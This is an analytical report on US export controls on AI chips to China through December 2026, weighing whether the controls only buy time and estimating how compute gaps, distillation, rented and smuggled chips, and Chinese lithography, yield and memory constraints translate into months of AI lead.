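# Chip export controls on China as a depreciating asset, and the value of buying time

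## The controls and the argument that they only buy time

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. Two administrations have widened the restrictions, relaxed some and widened them again. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), described their purpose as limiting Chinese companies' ability to obtain the computing power, or compute, that frontier AI needs. Supporters and critics often agree that China will eventually make its own advanced chips, but they disagree about when it will do so and what will have happened by then.

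One argument treats the controls as a depreciating asset. On this view, they give the United States a lead over China in AI, but the lead shrinks as Chinese factories improve, so the controls are worth their drawbacks only if something decisive happens before the lead is gone. The event usually proposed is the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

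### What the controls cover

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple calculations at once. This suits AI because an AI model consists of billions of numbers, and using the model means repeatedly multiplying and adding them. The best-known AI chips descend from the graphics processing unit, which the American company Nvidia developed for computer games. Only a few companies can manufacture such chips, as ABC News explained in *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), and Nvidia relies on one of them, the Taiwanese firm TSMC, to make the chips it designs.

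Developers use the chips mainly to train and run models. In training, they feed a model enormous amounts of data and adjust its numbers until it performs well, which can occupy thousands of chips for months. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less compute per question but continues for as long as people use it. Laboratories also use many chips for experiments that never become products.

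A chip shortage can limit either the training of an AI model or its use. The chip analyst Dylan Patel has said that training a model "does effectively nothing" by itself, because economic growth and military strength come from running it on a large scale. The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), an American research group, quoted him in its early-2025 brief *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*. On that view, China could train or copy an excellent model and still lack the chips to run it at that scale.

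Washington controls access to compute at four points:

- Chip controls limit the sale of finished AI chips to China and to Chinese companies elsewhere.
- Equipment controls limit the sale of the machines, parts and services that a factory needs to make advanced chips. The most important machines are for lithography, the printing of circuits with ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and China cannot buy it. Chinese factories rely on the older deep ultraviolet type (DUV).
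- A separate control covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that sits beside the processor. Without it an AI chip spends much of its time waiting for data.
- Since November 2026, restrictions have also reached rented compute. A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip may still be able to use one over the internet, in a data centre in another country.

The controls cover much more than American exports because the United States claims jurisdiction over many foreign goods that contain American technology or are made with American tools. A chip shipped directly from Taiwan to China can therefore need an American licence.

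### From October 2022 to December 2026

The first round of controls, in October 2022, restricted chips based on how fast they calculate and how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 with slower connections, which it could legally sell to China. The second round, in October 2023, restricted such chips too by focusing on calculating performance. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, it also required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China, so a Chinese firm could no longer simply take delivery in a third country.

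In December 2024 the Biden administration extended the controls further into the chip supply chain, covering more foreign-made equipment and adding high-bandwidth memory. A month later it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

The next large change loosened the controls. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a more powerful relative of the H100, to approved Chinese customers. He did not extend this to Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation. The licensing rule followed in January 2026 with several conditions (Federal Register, 2026). Shipments of a given chip to China may not exceed half the volume that goes to American customers. Buyers must screen their own users, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States.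 Because of the testing requirement, the chips travel from Taiwan to the United States, where the government collects a 25 per cent tariff on them, before they go to China.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Washington had approved ten buyers, but Beijing restricted the imports. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company was no longer shipping the chips and had no current plans to resume.

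By then Washington had restricted access to rented compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, announced *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide significant compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. BIS reviews applications case by case. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt. The rule also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be passed on, though companies with American headquarters are exempt from this requirement if exporters file reports.

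The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. That is small by industry standards. According to press reports in early 2025, a single Chinese laboratory, DeepSeek, had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation.

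As of the start of December 2026, exporters need a licence to sell advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, wherever those companies take delivery. The H200 and similar chips are still eligible for case-by-case approval, but Nvidia is not shipping them. The controls on equipment and high-bandwidth memory remain in force. The remote-access rule is also in force, though data centres that already served Chinese customers on a large scale have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. The November rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends until 10 January 2027 a rule that would extend the BIS blacklist to the affiliates of blacklisted companies.

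The policy is still unsettled. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said in late November that Washington would tighten the controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, as Tao reported in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026). Frequent changes of direction complicate any estimate of what the controls achieve, because the controls of 2023 differed from those of mid-2026.

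### The argument, step by step

Stated carefully, the argument that the controls only buy time has three premises and two conclusions:

1. The controls delay China's access to advanced compute, but they cannot prevent it for good.
2. China's capacity to make its own AI chips is growing.
3. The extra lead that the controls provide therefore shrinks over time.
4. The controls have costs.
5. They are therefore worth having only if something decisive happens while the lead lasts.

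"Lead" here means how many months the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones. The controls account for only part of it, since American companies would probably have some lead without them. Depreciation is the shrinking of the part that comes from the controls. The "something decisive" in the last step is often called a window, meaning a limited period in which being ahead has effects that outlast the lead.

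Good evidence supports the first premise. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, was selling chips of the 7-nanometre generation by July 2022 although it had no EUV machines. (Smaller numbers mean newer generations; TSMC was making 3-nanometre chips by early 2025.) But the delay was also substantial. Gregory Allen, an analyst whose work ICLE cited, found that the controls had held SMIC's monthly 7-nanometre output to the low tens of thousands of wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut), far below the hundreds of thousands it had planned.

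Scale also matters to the controls' defenders. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, argued that the controls could stop China from getting millions of chips, though they weren't designed to keep out a few tens of thousands. He argued that smugglers can hide a billion dollars of trade but not a hundred billion.

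Few dispute the second premise, but the conclusion in step 3 follows from it less easily than it seems to. What matters is China's compute relative to America's, which is also growing. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), the research firm Rhodium Group projected the ratio of all compute installed in the United States to all compute available to Chinese firms. If Washington enforced strict controls, the ratio would be 12 to 1 in 2027. By 2030 it would fall to 5 to 1 if Chinese chip production expanded well, but rise to 17 to 1 if production expanded poorly. In the second case, the gap widens even though China's capacity grows. The claim that the controls depreciate is therefore a forecast about both countries' growth rates, and someone who accepts the first two premises can still reject step 3 for the next several years.

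The costs in step 4 include lost sales for American companies. The $2.4 billion that Nvidia earned in one quarter under tight licensing gives some idea of the amounts. Equipment makers seem to have suffered less. SemiAnalysis, an analysis firm quoted by ICLE, found that other customers made up for the lost sales within a few quarters. Allies also have to give up business, and ASML made 29 per cent of its 2023 sales in China.

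The drawback that is hardest to measure is a greater risk of war over Taiwan. While China depends on TSMC's factories, a war that destroyed them would hurt China badly, which gives Beijing a reason to avoid one. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter *Stratechery*, has warned that cutting China off from TSMC weakens that deterrent. Nobody can say by how much, but even a small increase in the chance of war could do more harm than all the lost sales.

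The step from 4 to 5 is the weakest. A delivery van loses value every year and can still earn back its purchase price. Similarly, the controls would be worthwhile without any decisive event if the lead were useful enough in ordinary years, for instance by keeping Chinese weapons or cyber operations a little behind. The "only if" therefore needs a further premise that people who use the argument rarely state, which is that a lead of some months is worth little in normal times and a great deal during a window. That may well be true, but facts about Chinese factories can't establish it because it is a claim about the value of being ahead.

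### How the argument took shape in early 2025

The argument became prominent over a few weeks in early 2025. In January DeepSeek released R1, a model that nearly matched OpenAI's best reasoning model on some tasks, reportedly at a small fraction of the expected training cost. Many observers asked whether the controls had failed.

Thompson answered on 27 January that the controls were a mistake over the long run. He argued that by refusing to sell to China, the United States was encouraging future competition in an industry it dominated. A month later he proposed dropping the restrictions on chips while tightening those on chipmaking tools.

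Amodei drew the opposite conclusion from the same events. He judged DeepSeek's model to be roughly level with American models seven to ten months older, and its low cost to be about what one would expect from the general fall in training costs. Cheaper training would not reduce the demand for chips, since companies would spend the savings on smarter models. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to need millions of chips and most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get the chips by then, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, "at least temporarily".

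Like the critics, Amodei did not claim that the controls could hold China back indefinitely. He claimed only that Chinese chips would not be competitive "any time soon". His argument depended on the date, and most of his essay would have been irrelevant if he had expected the same technology in 2040.

Patel made both halves of the argument on a podcast on 3 February. China "will win because of these restrictions long-term", he said, "unless AI does something in the short-term". On the same programme, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert was more cautious about dates. He said the heads of AI companies had been promising powerful AI in two years for some time and had their own incentives. He added a few years to their forecasts and arrived at 2030 or slightly later.

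ICLE then presented the two positions as a choice between forecasts. If transformative AI arrives within two or three years, the controls could keep China from using it on a large scale when it matters most. If it takes ten years or more, China will probably have built its own industry, and the controls will mainly have cost American firms revenue and sped up their competitors' development. The brief recommended neither policy. Its framing is useful but omits the timelines in between, such as Lambert's guess of about five years. On those timelines, the better policy depends on how quickly the lead shrinks, which the brief did not try to measure.

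The same dispute continued in December 2026, but according to Rhodium Group the decisive event was now recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic and others believe that the United States has only months left to use its advantage in compute. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and others see recursive self-improvement as one more step in the ordinary development of AI, and fear that tighter controls would make China self-sufficient in AI chips sooner.

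### Two kinds of depreciation

Patel said that China would win *because of* the restrictions. This is a stronger claim than the five steps require. The steps assume only that Chinese chipmaking improves over time, while Patel's remark implies that the controls speed up that improvement. The two ideas often appear together, but they involve different causes and call for different policies.

The first kind of depreciation comes with time. Engineers gain experience, factories raise their output and suppliers learn to make better tools. Much of this would happen whatever Washington did. SMIC's 7-nanometre chips were on sale three months before the first round of controls, but they are only a partial example because the United States had already imposed narrower sanctions on SMIC and its customer Huawei.

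The second kind comes from using the control. When Chinese companies cannot buy from Nvidia, they order from domestic suppliers, who gain revenue and practice. After Nvidia's shipments stopped in November 2026, the telecom analyst Ma Jihua told the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, that a long halt could speed up the move to domestic chips, as Tao reported. The newspaper has an interest in making American pressure look futile, but buyers who lose one supplier do ordinarily turn to others.

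Scarcity can also encourage better software. DeepSeek's engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to manage communication between chips, which partly made up for the slow connections that American rules had forced on the chip. Observers disagree about whether the controls caused this ingenuity. The investor Nat Friedman wondered whether sanctions teach Chinese laboratories to do more with less. Amodei replied in effect that DeepSeek had not been much shorter of chips than its American rivals, and that its engineers were just very good.

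If export controls weaken mainly with time, the United States gains nothing by waiting, because an unused control loses force as fast as one in use. It then makes sense to apply controls early and fully. If they weaken mainly through use, there is a case for continuing to sell chips so that China stays dependent, then cutting off supply when the decisive moment approaches. However, the chips already sold would stay in Chinese data centres, and the government would have to recognise that moment in time to act.

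A small formal model makes the distinction precise. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, studied companies that withhold AI models rather than countries that withhold chips, but the structure carries over. A rival who is denied something finds an adequate substitute at a certain yearly rate, λ, so that the average wait is 1/λ years. The rate has two parts:

λ = λ₀ + k·e

Here λ₀ is the baseline rate, *e* is the effort the rival puts into finding a substitute, and *k* is how much each unit of effort adds to the rate. For chips, λ₀ roughly corresponds to depreciation with time and *k·e* to depreciation through use. Suppose, for illustration, that the baseline is 0.1 a year. The control then lasts ten years on average and has a 74 per cent chance of still holding after three years. If the control provokes enough effort to add another 0.1, the average falls to five years and the chance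 to 55 per cent.

The model fits China's case imperfectly, because it assumes a substitute arrives all at once, whereas China's supply of chips grows gradually, and because China would be making some of this effort even without American controls. One of Commey's results is still useful here. A rational rival would put more effort into a substitute when the thing withheld is more valuable. If Beijing came to believe that AGI was close, it would have more reason to invest in its own chips, and the controls would lose their effect faster just as the critical period approached.

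## How a shortage of chips becomes a delay in AI

Supporters and critics of US chip export controls both measure the controls' effect in months of delay. To convert a chip shortage into a delay, they have to assume something about how AI laboratories use their chips.

A laboratory that is short of chips has to make its training runs smaller or slower. A run that takes three months on 100,000 chips would take two and a half years on 10,000 of them, and by then better models would exist. In practice the laboratory trains a smaller model or uses less data, and gets a weaker model. Its research also slows down, because developers test new methods in many small experiments before committing to a large run, and with fewer chips they can run fewer experiments. Both problems delay the arrival of a model of a given quality.

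The shortage also limits how many copies of a finished model the laboratory can run at once. This limit is separate from any delay in building the model, and it doesn't show up when people compare models. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) counted avoiding all of these effects among the advantages of having the most compute.

### Converting a compute gap into months

The simplest conversion considers only the size of training runs. Suppose that the largest American runs grow by a factor *g* every year, and that the largest Chinese runs are always *G* times smaller. Chinese developers then reach any given size *L* years after the Americans, where *L* is the time American runs take to grow by a factor of *G*. In symbols, *g* to the power *L* equals *G*, which gives:

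lead in years = ln(compute gap) / ln(yearly growth factor of frontier training compute)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With a tenfold gap and fourfold annual growth, the lead is 2.30 divided by 1.39, or about 1.7 years. Doubling the gap adds ln 2 / ln 4, or exactly six months, whether the gap goes from two to four or from ten to twenty. Each further half-year of lead requires Washington to halve China's compute again. Leaks also do more damage when the controls work well, because a country with few chips needs only a few more to double its supply.

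Fourfold growth is now at the low end of the estimates. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in its *Trends in AI* dashboard (updated 5 November 2026) that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. At fivefold growth, a tenfold gap in compute equals 1.4 years of growth, and doubling the gap adds a little over five months.

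| Compute gap | Lead at 2.5-fold growth | Lead at fourfold growth | Lead at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 to 1 | 16 months | 11 months | 9 months |
| 10 to 1 | 30 months | 20 months | 17 months |
| 20 to 1 | 39 months | 26 months | 22 months |

The column for 2.5-fold growth reflects the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter, which grows at about that rate. Training runs have grown faster, partly because the leading laboratories have taken a rising share of the world's chips, which can't continue forever. Epoch AI has pointed out that once a few laboratories hold most of the compute, they can expand only as fast as total production. The growth factor would then fall, and the same compute gap would correspond to a delay of more months, though each month would bring less progress.

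Estimates of the gap depend on what people count. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that 72 per cent of global AI compute since 2022 had landed in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research group Forethought, used nine to one for total compute. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* used ten to one in November 2025. These differences hardly matter because the lead in time depends on the logarithm of the ratio. At fivefold annual growth, ratios between seven and ten correspond to leads of about 15 to 17 months.

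### How far behind Chinese models are

The measured leads are much shorter. Researchers usually take a Chinese model's score on a set of tests, find the first American model that reached the same score, and count the days between the two models.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained numbers, or weights, so that anyone can run them. On 3 December 2026 the best of these was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI. It scored 337 on an index that puts old and new models on a common scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, but it grew by a day every day after that because nobody released a better open-weight model.

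Raschka compared open models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing China with the United States. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, even though American export controls do not limit Amazon's chip purchases. Some of the lag between open and closed models must therefore have other causes, such as differences in skill or in how much a company chooses to spend on the model.

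A direct comparison of the two countries gives a longer lead. Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 had been American, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The gap seems to have narrowed during 2026. Epoch AI put the average lag of the best open-weight models at four months from January onwards. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months by a different method, using the evaluator METR's data on how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time the task takes a person.

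Chinese models are further behind in some fields than in others. In October 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis by Barry, found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.AI, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tracks the same field, measured a gap of four to seven months in 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In April, American government testers judged DeepSeek's newest model to be about eight months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3 then narrowed the gap in July.

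Most of the measurements from 2026 lie between three and eight months, and the choice of tests explains part of the spread. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warned against using one fixed set of tests for all years, because each test belongs to a particular era of AI. Once most models can pass an old test, it no longer measures how far ahead the leaders are. Developers can also tune a model to well-known public tests, which makes it look closer to the frontier than it is.

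A bigger problem is that all these methods use public models. As Raschka noted, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. If American companies hold back their best systems for longer than Chinese companies do, the true lead is longer than the measured one. The true lead matters more than the measured one for a window that depends on AI speeding up AI research, since a laboratory can use its private models for that research.

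At the end of November 2026, some commentators expected the lead to grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, wrote that Chinese models might fall behind by up to nine months, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, described a lead growing from between three and six months to nine months. The restrictions were then less than two weeks old, so the measurements of early December neither support nor refute these forecasts.

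### Why the measured lead is shorter than the formula's

The formula predicts individual models even less accurately than averages. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with about 4.2 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. It estimates that Grok 4, released that July by the American company xAI, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶, or 120 times as many, though it labels this figure speculative. If computing power grows fivefold a year, a 120-fold gap should mean a lag of three years. Yet the two models scored almost the same on Epoch AI's capabilities index, 145 for Kimi and 147 for Grok. OpenAI's o3 had passed Kimi's score in April 2025, about seven months before Kimi came out.

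Better methods explain much of this, because they let a developer reach the same quality with less compute. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cited an Epoch AI estimate from early 2025 that improvements in algorithms were equivalent to tripling compute every year. Methods also spread between developers. DeepSeek published papers on its methods, and researchers at American universities soon reproduced some of the results. CSIS added that American companies had already discovered some of the same methods and kept them secret.

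Sharing methods shortens the lead that a compute gap provides. If every improvement reached Chinese laboratories at once, they would benefit from threefold growth in efficiency as well as fivefold growth in compute, or fifteenfold growth combined. A tenfold compute gap would then give a lead of ln 10 / ln 15, or 0.85 years, which is about ten months instead of 17. This is an extreme case, since methods take time to spread and companies keep some of them secret.

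National totals also exaggerate the gap between individual laboratories. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, and that the American chips would be better. But it argued that the decisive question was whether China could gather enough compute for at least one laboratory to match the Americans. American compute is spread across several leading laboratories and many other users. Parrack estimated that one leading American laboratory had only about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart. If the laboratories share methods, that gap amounts to ln 3.5 / ln 15 years, or between five and six months.

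That is close to what researchers have measured. The inputs are rough, so the match is partly luck, but shared methods and concentrated chips could explain most of the difference without distillation.

Concentrating chips only helps up to a point, however. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes one of China's largest AI data centres, which has computing power equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The largest known American site has 18 times as much, equal to 1.5 million H100s. A Chinese laboratory can link several sites for one training run, though this is harder than using one. CSIS expected China's approach to work while the largest runs needed hundreds of thousands of chips, but to fail once they needed millions.

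#### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The answers contain some of what the stronger model's developer learned at great expense, so the developer using them needs less compute to reach a given quality.

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, can help a developer catch up but is a poor way to get ahead. The developer will always lag somewhat, because it can't begin until it has access to the stronger model, and it then has to gather the answers and train on them. The method also doesn't help a follower when the leader keeps its best model private or gets better at detecting suspicious requests.

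American companies have tried to do that, with some success, according to anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026. It missed the date partly because of safeguards against distillation, one person said, and the new limits on rented compute could push the release into 2027. Anthropic has also described distillation and loopholes in the chip controls as ways for Chinese firms to catch up. Anthropic competes with those firms and has lobbied for tighter controls, but the delay at Z.AI suggests it is right that distillation matters to at least one of them.

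#### Chips that the national counts miss

The location of chips is a poor guide to who uses them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that three-quarters of the computing power in its data set was in the United States and 15 per cent in China, but noted that customers elsewhere can rent many of these systems. Chinese companies rented computing power abroad on a large scale. In an interview for *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026), Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research estimated that overseas data centres supplied about 30 per cent of the AI compute available to Chinese firms. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had expected this overseas supply to grow from the equivalent of one million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later.

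The formula gives a rough estimate of the rule's potential effect. If Chinese firms lost all their overseas compute and replaced none of it, they would keep 70 per cent of their total, and the compute gap would grow by a factor of 1.4. At fivefold growth, this adds a little under three months to the lead, or less than two if methods spread freely. A lead of three to six months would become one of roughly five to nine, so the forecasts of nine months are at the top of the range that this loss alone could produce. The effect would be larger later, because the rule also stops the overseas supply from nearly tripling.

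Averages don't show how much companies differ. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases, and people familiar with the matter told The Business Times that this could become 12 months or more if it lost all its overseas compute. By Raschka's method, if a model is two months behind at release, the lag grows to eight months by the time a successor arrives six months later, or to 14 months if the successor takes a year. This is an upper limit for China even if the estimate for Moonshot is right, because another Chinese laboratory could release a better model in the meantime.

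CSIS left smuggled chips out of its Chinese total because nobody can count them reliably, so the real compute gap is smaller than its figures imply. Chinese companies hardly needed to smuggle chips while Nvidia could still sell them the H800 and A800, which were nearly as good as the restricted originals. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China from October 2022 to October 2023, though this included some chips of other kinds. Laboratories kept using their H800s and A800s after Washington banned further sales. A rule change affects only future purchases, so its full effect on models may take a year or more to appear. CSIS attributed much of DeepSeek's success in early 2025 to this lag.

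In November 2026 Washington restricted chip rentals while American companies were strengthening their defences against distillation and Nvidia was stopping its licensed sales. If the American lead grows in 2027, it will be hard to tell which of these changes caused it. It is equally hard to tell how much of the existing lead came from the controls.

*How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection by Council on Foreign Relations fellows McGuire, Duffy and colleagues, credits the controls with helping American firms gain a seven-month lead. The evidence hardly supports a stronger claim than that the controls helped, since nobody has observed the same years without them.

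### How compute speeds up research

The formula leaves out experiments, which Parrack tried to include. More compute lets a laboratory run more experiments at once and, now that AI does part of the work, run more AI systems as researchers. But some experiments depend on the results of others, so research speed rises more slowly than compute. Parrack estimated that a 3.5-fold compute advantage might make research about 1.9 times as fast, assuming that both laboratories have equally capable AI. That is close to the square root of 3.5. If research speed does rise with the square root of the compute advantage, doubling the advantage would make research about 40 per cent faster.

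A laboratory that works faster than its rival should have a growing lead. If nothing leaked, a laboratory working 1.9 times as fast would gain nearly 11 months of the rival's work every year. Since 2023, the measured lead has not grown at that rate. Perhaps leaks cancel most of the gain, or perhaps the speed advantage used to be smaller because AI did less of the research. If the second explanation is right, the lead should begin to widen even if the compute gap stays the same.

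### Fewer running copies

A model gets the same test score whether its developer can run a thousand copies or ten million. Comparisons of models therefore miss how a chip shortage limits their use. With a tenth of the chips, a country can run about a tenth as many copies of the same model. Doubling the compute gap adds only five or six months to the lead, but it halves the number of copies the country with fewer chips can run.

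RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but that the United States would still own far more and better chips, which it could use to change its economy. Parrack argued that if the two countries' models were equally good, a ninefold lead in total compute would let the United States deploy roughly nine times as many AI workers.

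A Chinese laboratory that is short of chips can stay close to the frontier by reserving them for training and letting customers wait. The American lead in models can therefore be short even when China's chip shortage is severe. Parrack gave an example in which China has one unit of compute, the United States has nine, and each uses half a unit for research. That leaves China half a unit for deployment and the United States 8.5, or 17 times as much.

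More efficient models can make up for some of the chip shortage. Z.AI says that a new design lets its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), match models three or four times its size. Smaller models generally need less compute per answer. Foreign companies can also run China's open-weight models on their own chips, which spreads the models abroad but doesn't give Chinese factories or ministries more compute.

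Chinese executives have described both effects. Tencent was concerned mainly about later models, and said on 18 November 2026 that reduced access to compute could lengthen the development of a future version of its Hunyuan model. "It sets everyone back in China," its president, Martin Lau, told investors, as Kok and colleagues reported. Alibaba's problem is largely serving customers. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said a day after Tencent's statement that the company might scale back its long-term target for data centres. Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud and compute services had risen by 53 per cent in a year. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) quotes a consultant as saying that Chinese businesses still had a lot of "untapped demand".

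Executives have some reason to stress the shortage, because it gives them an excuse for late products. But they were giving investors bad news, and their companies' behaviour fits what they said. Chinese firms hurried to secure overseas Nvidia capacity before the rule appeared, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). Inside China, buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the latest chips. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, told Kok and colleagues that start-ups such as Moonshot would suffer most, because they would have to rent compute from larger rivals.

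Chinese chips are not yet an easy replacement for Western ones. SemiAnalysis found that using Huawei's chips had delayed the training of one DeepSeek model, and that DeepSeek still produced most of its output on Western hardware. However, EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reported that Alibaba told investors its cloud growth would slow over the coming year and return to its earlier pace in 2028, which implies that it expects to have enough chips by then.

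## How fast China's own chip production is closing the gap

The claim that China is "closing the gap" in AI chips can mean that its best chip is getting nearer to Nvidia's best, that its total output of computing power is catching up with America's, or that its factories will soon make enough for Chinese customers, whatever American companies have by then. One can happen without the others, since a country can build an excellent chip and still be unable to make many of them. The length of the American lead depends mainly on total compute, because the conversion from chips into months of lead uses the ratio of the two countries' totals.

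In late 2026 China is behind by all of these measures. Huawei, its leading AI chip designer, relies on SMIC to manufacture its chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's Ascend 950 does about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, and about a seventh as many as Nvidia's current B300. Huawei will make roughly 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Because Huawei's chips are also much slower, they will provide about 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia's.

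Chinese factories don't meet China's own needs either. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimated that smuggled and remotely rented chips make up almost half of China's AI compute. Chinese companies also own legally bought Nvidia chips, so domestic chips probably supply less than half of it. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, found that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had ended up in China. Part of their evidence is that China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. The mismatch comes from servers that pass through a third country, though some of them contain no AI chips.

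### Lithography, yield and memory

#### Lithography

Factories print a chip's circuits layer by layer. A finer pattern fits more transistors, the switches that do the calculating, into each square millimetre. DUV light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres, compared with 13.5 for EUV light, so DUV machines can't print the finest patterns in one step.

Chinese factories get around this with multipatterning, which makes one fine pattern out of several coarser steps. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei phone processor to study SMIC's newest process, N+3. They concluded that SMIC prints a pattern that repeats every 128 nanometres, then divides it through further processing into lines 32 nanometres apart. The result is about as dense as TSMC's N6, a process several generations old, but it costs more and is harder to control. Huawei's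 fastest core drew 4.5 watts, while a low-power Apple core did 20 per cent more work on one watt. Part of that difference comes from Huawei's designs rather than SMIC's factory.

SMIC's N+3 process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects this twofold difference to last until 2030, because SMIC can't get much beyond the 5-nanometre class without EUV machines.

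China is trying to build its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Epoch AI doubts that Chinese EUV machines will be ready before 2030.

#### Yield

Yield is the share of manufactured chips that work. Defects land at random across a wafer, and a single one can ruin a chip, so large chips fail more often than small ones. In a simple model:

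yield = e^(−D·A)

Here *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre and *A* is the area of the die, the piece of silicon that a factory cuts from the wafer. If *D* were 0.2, a figure chosen only for illustration, about 26 per cent of dies measuring 665 square millimetres would work, compared with about 45 per cent of dies measuring 400 square millimetres.

Those are roughly the die sizes in Huawei's older Ascend 910C and its new 950, each of which contains two logic dies. Huawei gave up some performance by using smaller dies, and Epoch AI thinks it did so mainly to improve yield, the share of dies that work. TSMC reportedly made many of the dies for the 910C, whereas the 950 depends much more on SMIC.

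#### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory currently limits Huawei's production more than lithography does. Each extra layer in a memory stack adds another chance of a fault. If each layer succeeds 97 per cent of the time, 78 per cent of eight-layer stacks work, but that falls to 43 per cent if each layer succeeds 90 per cent of the time.

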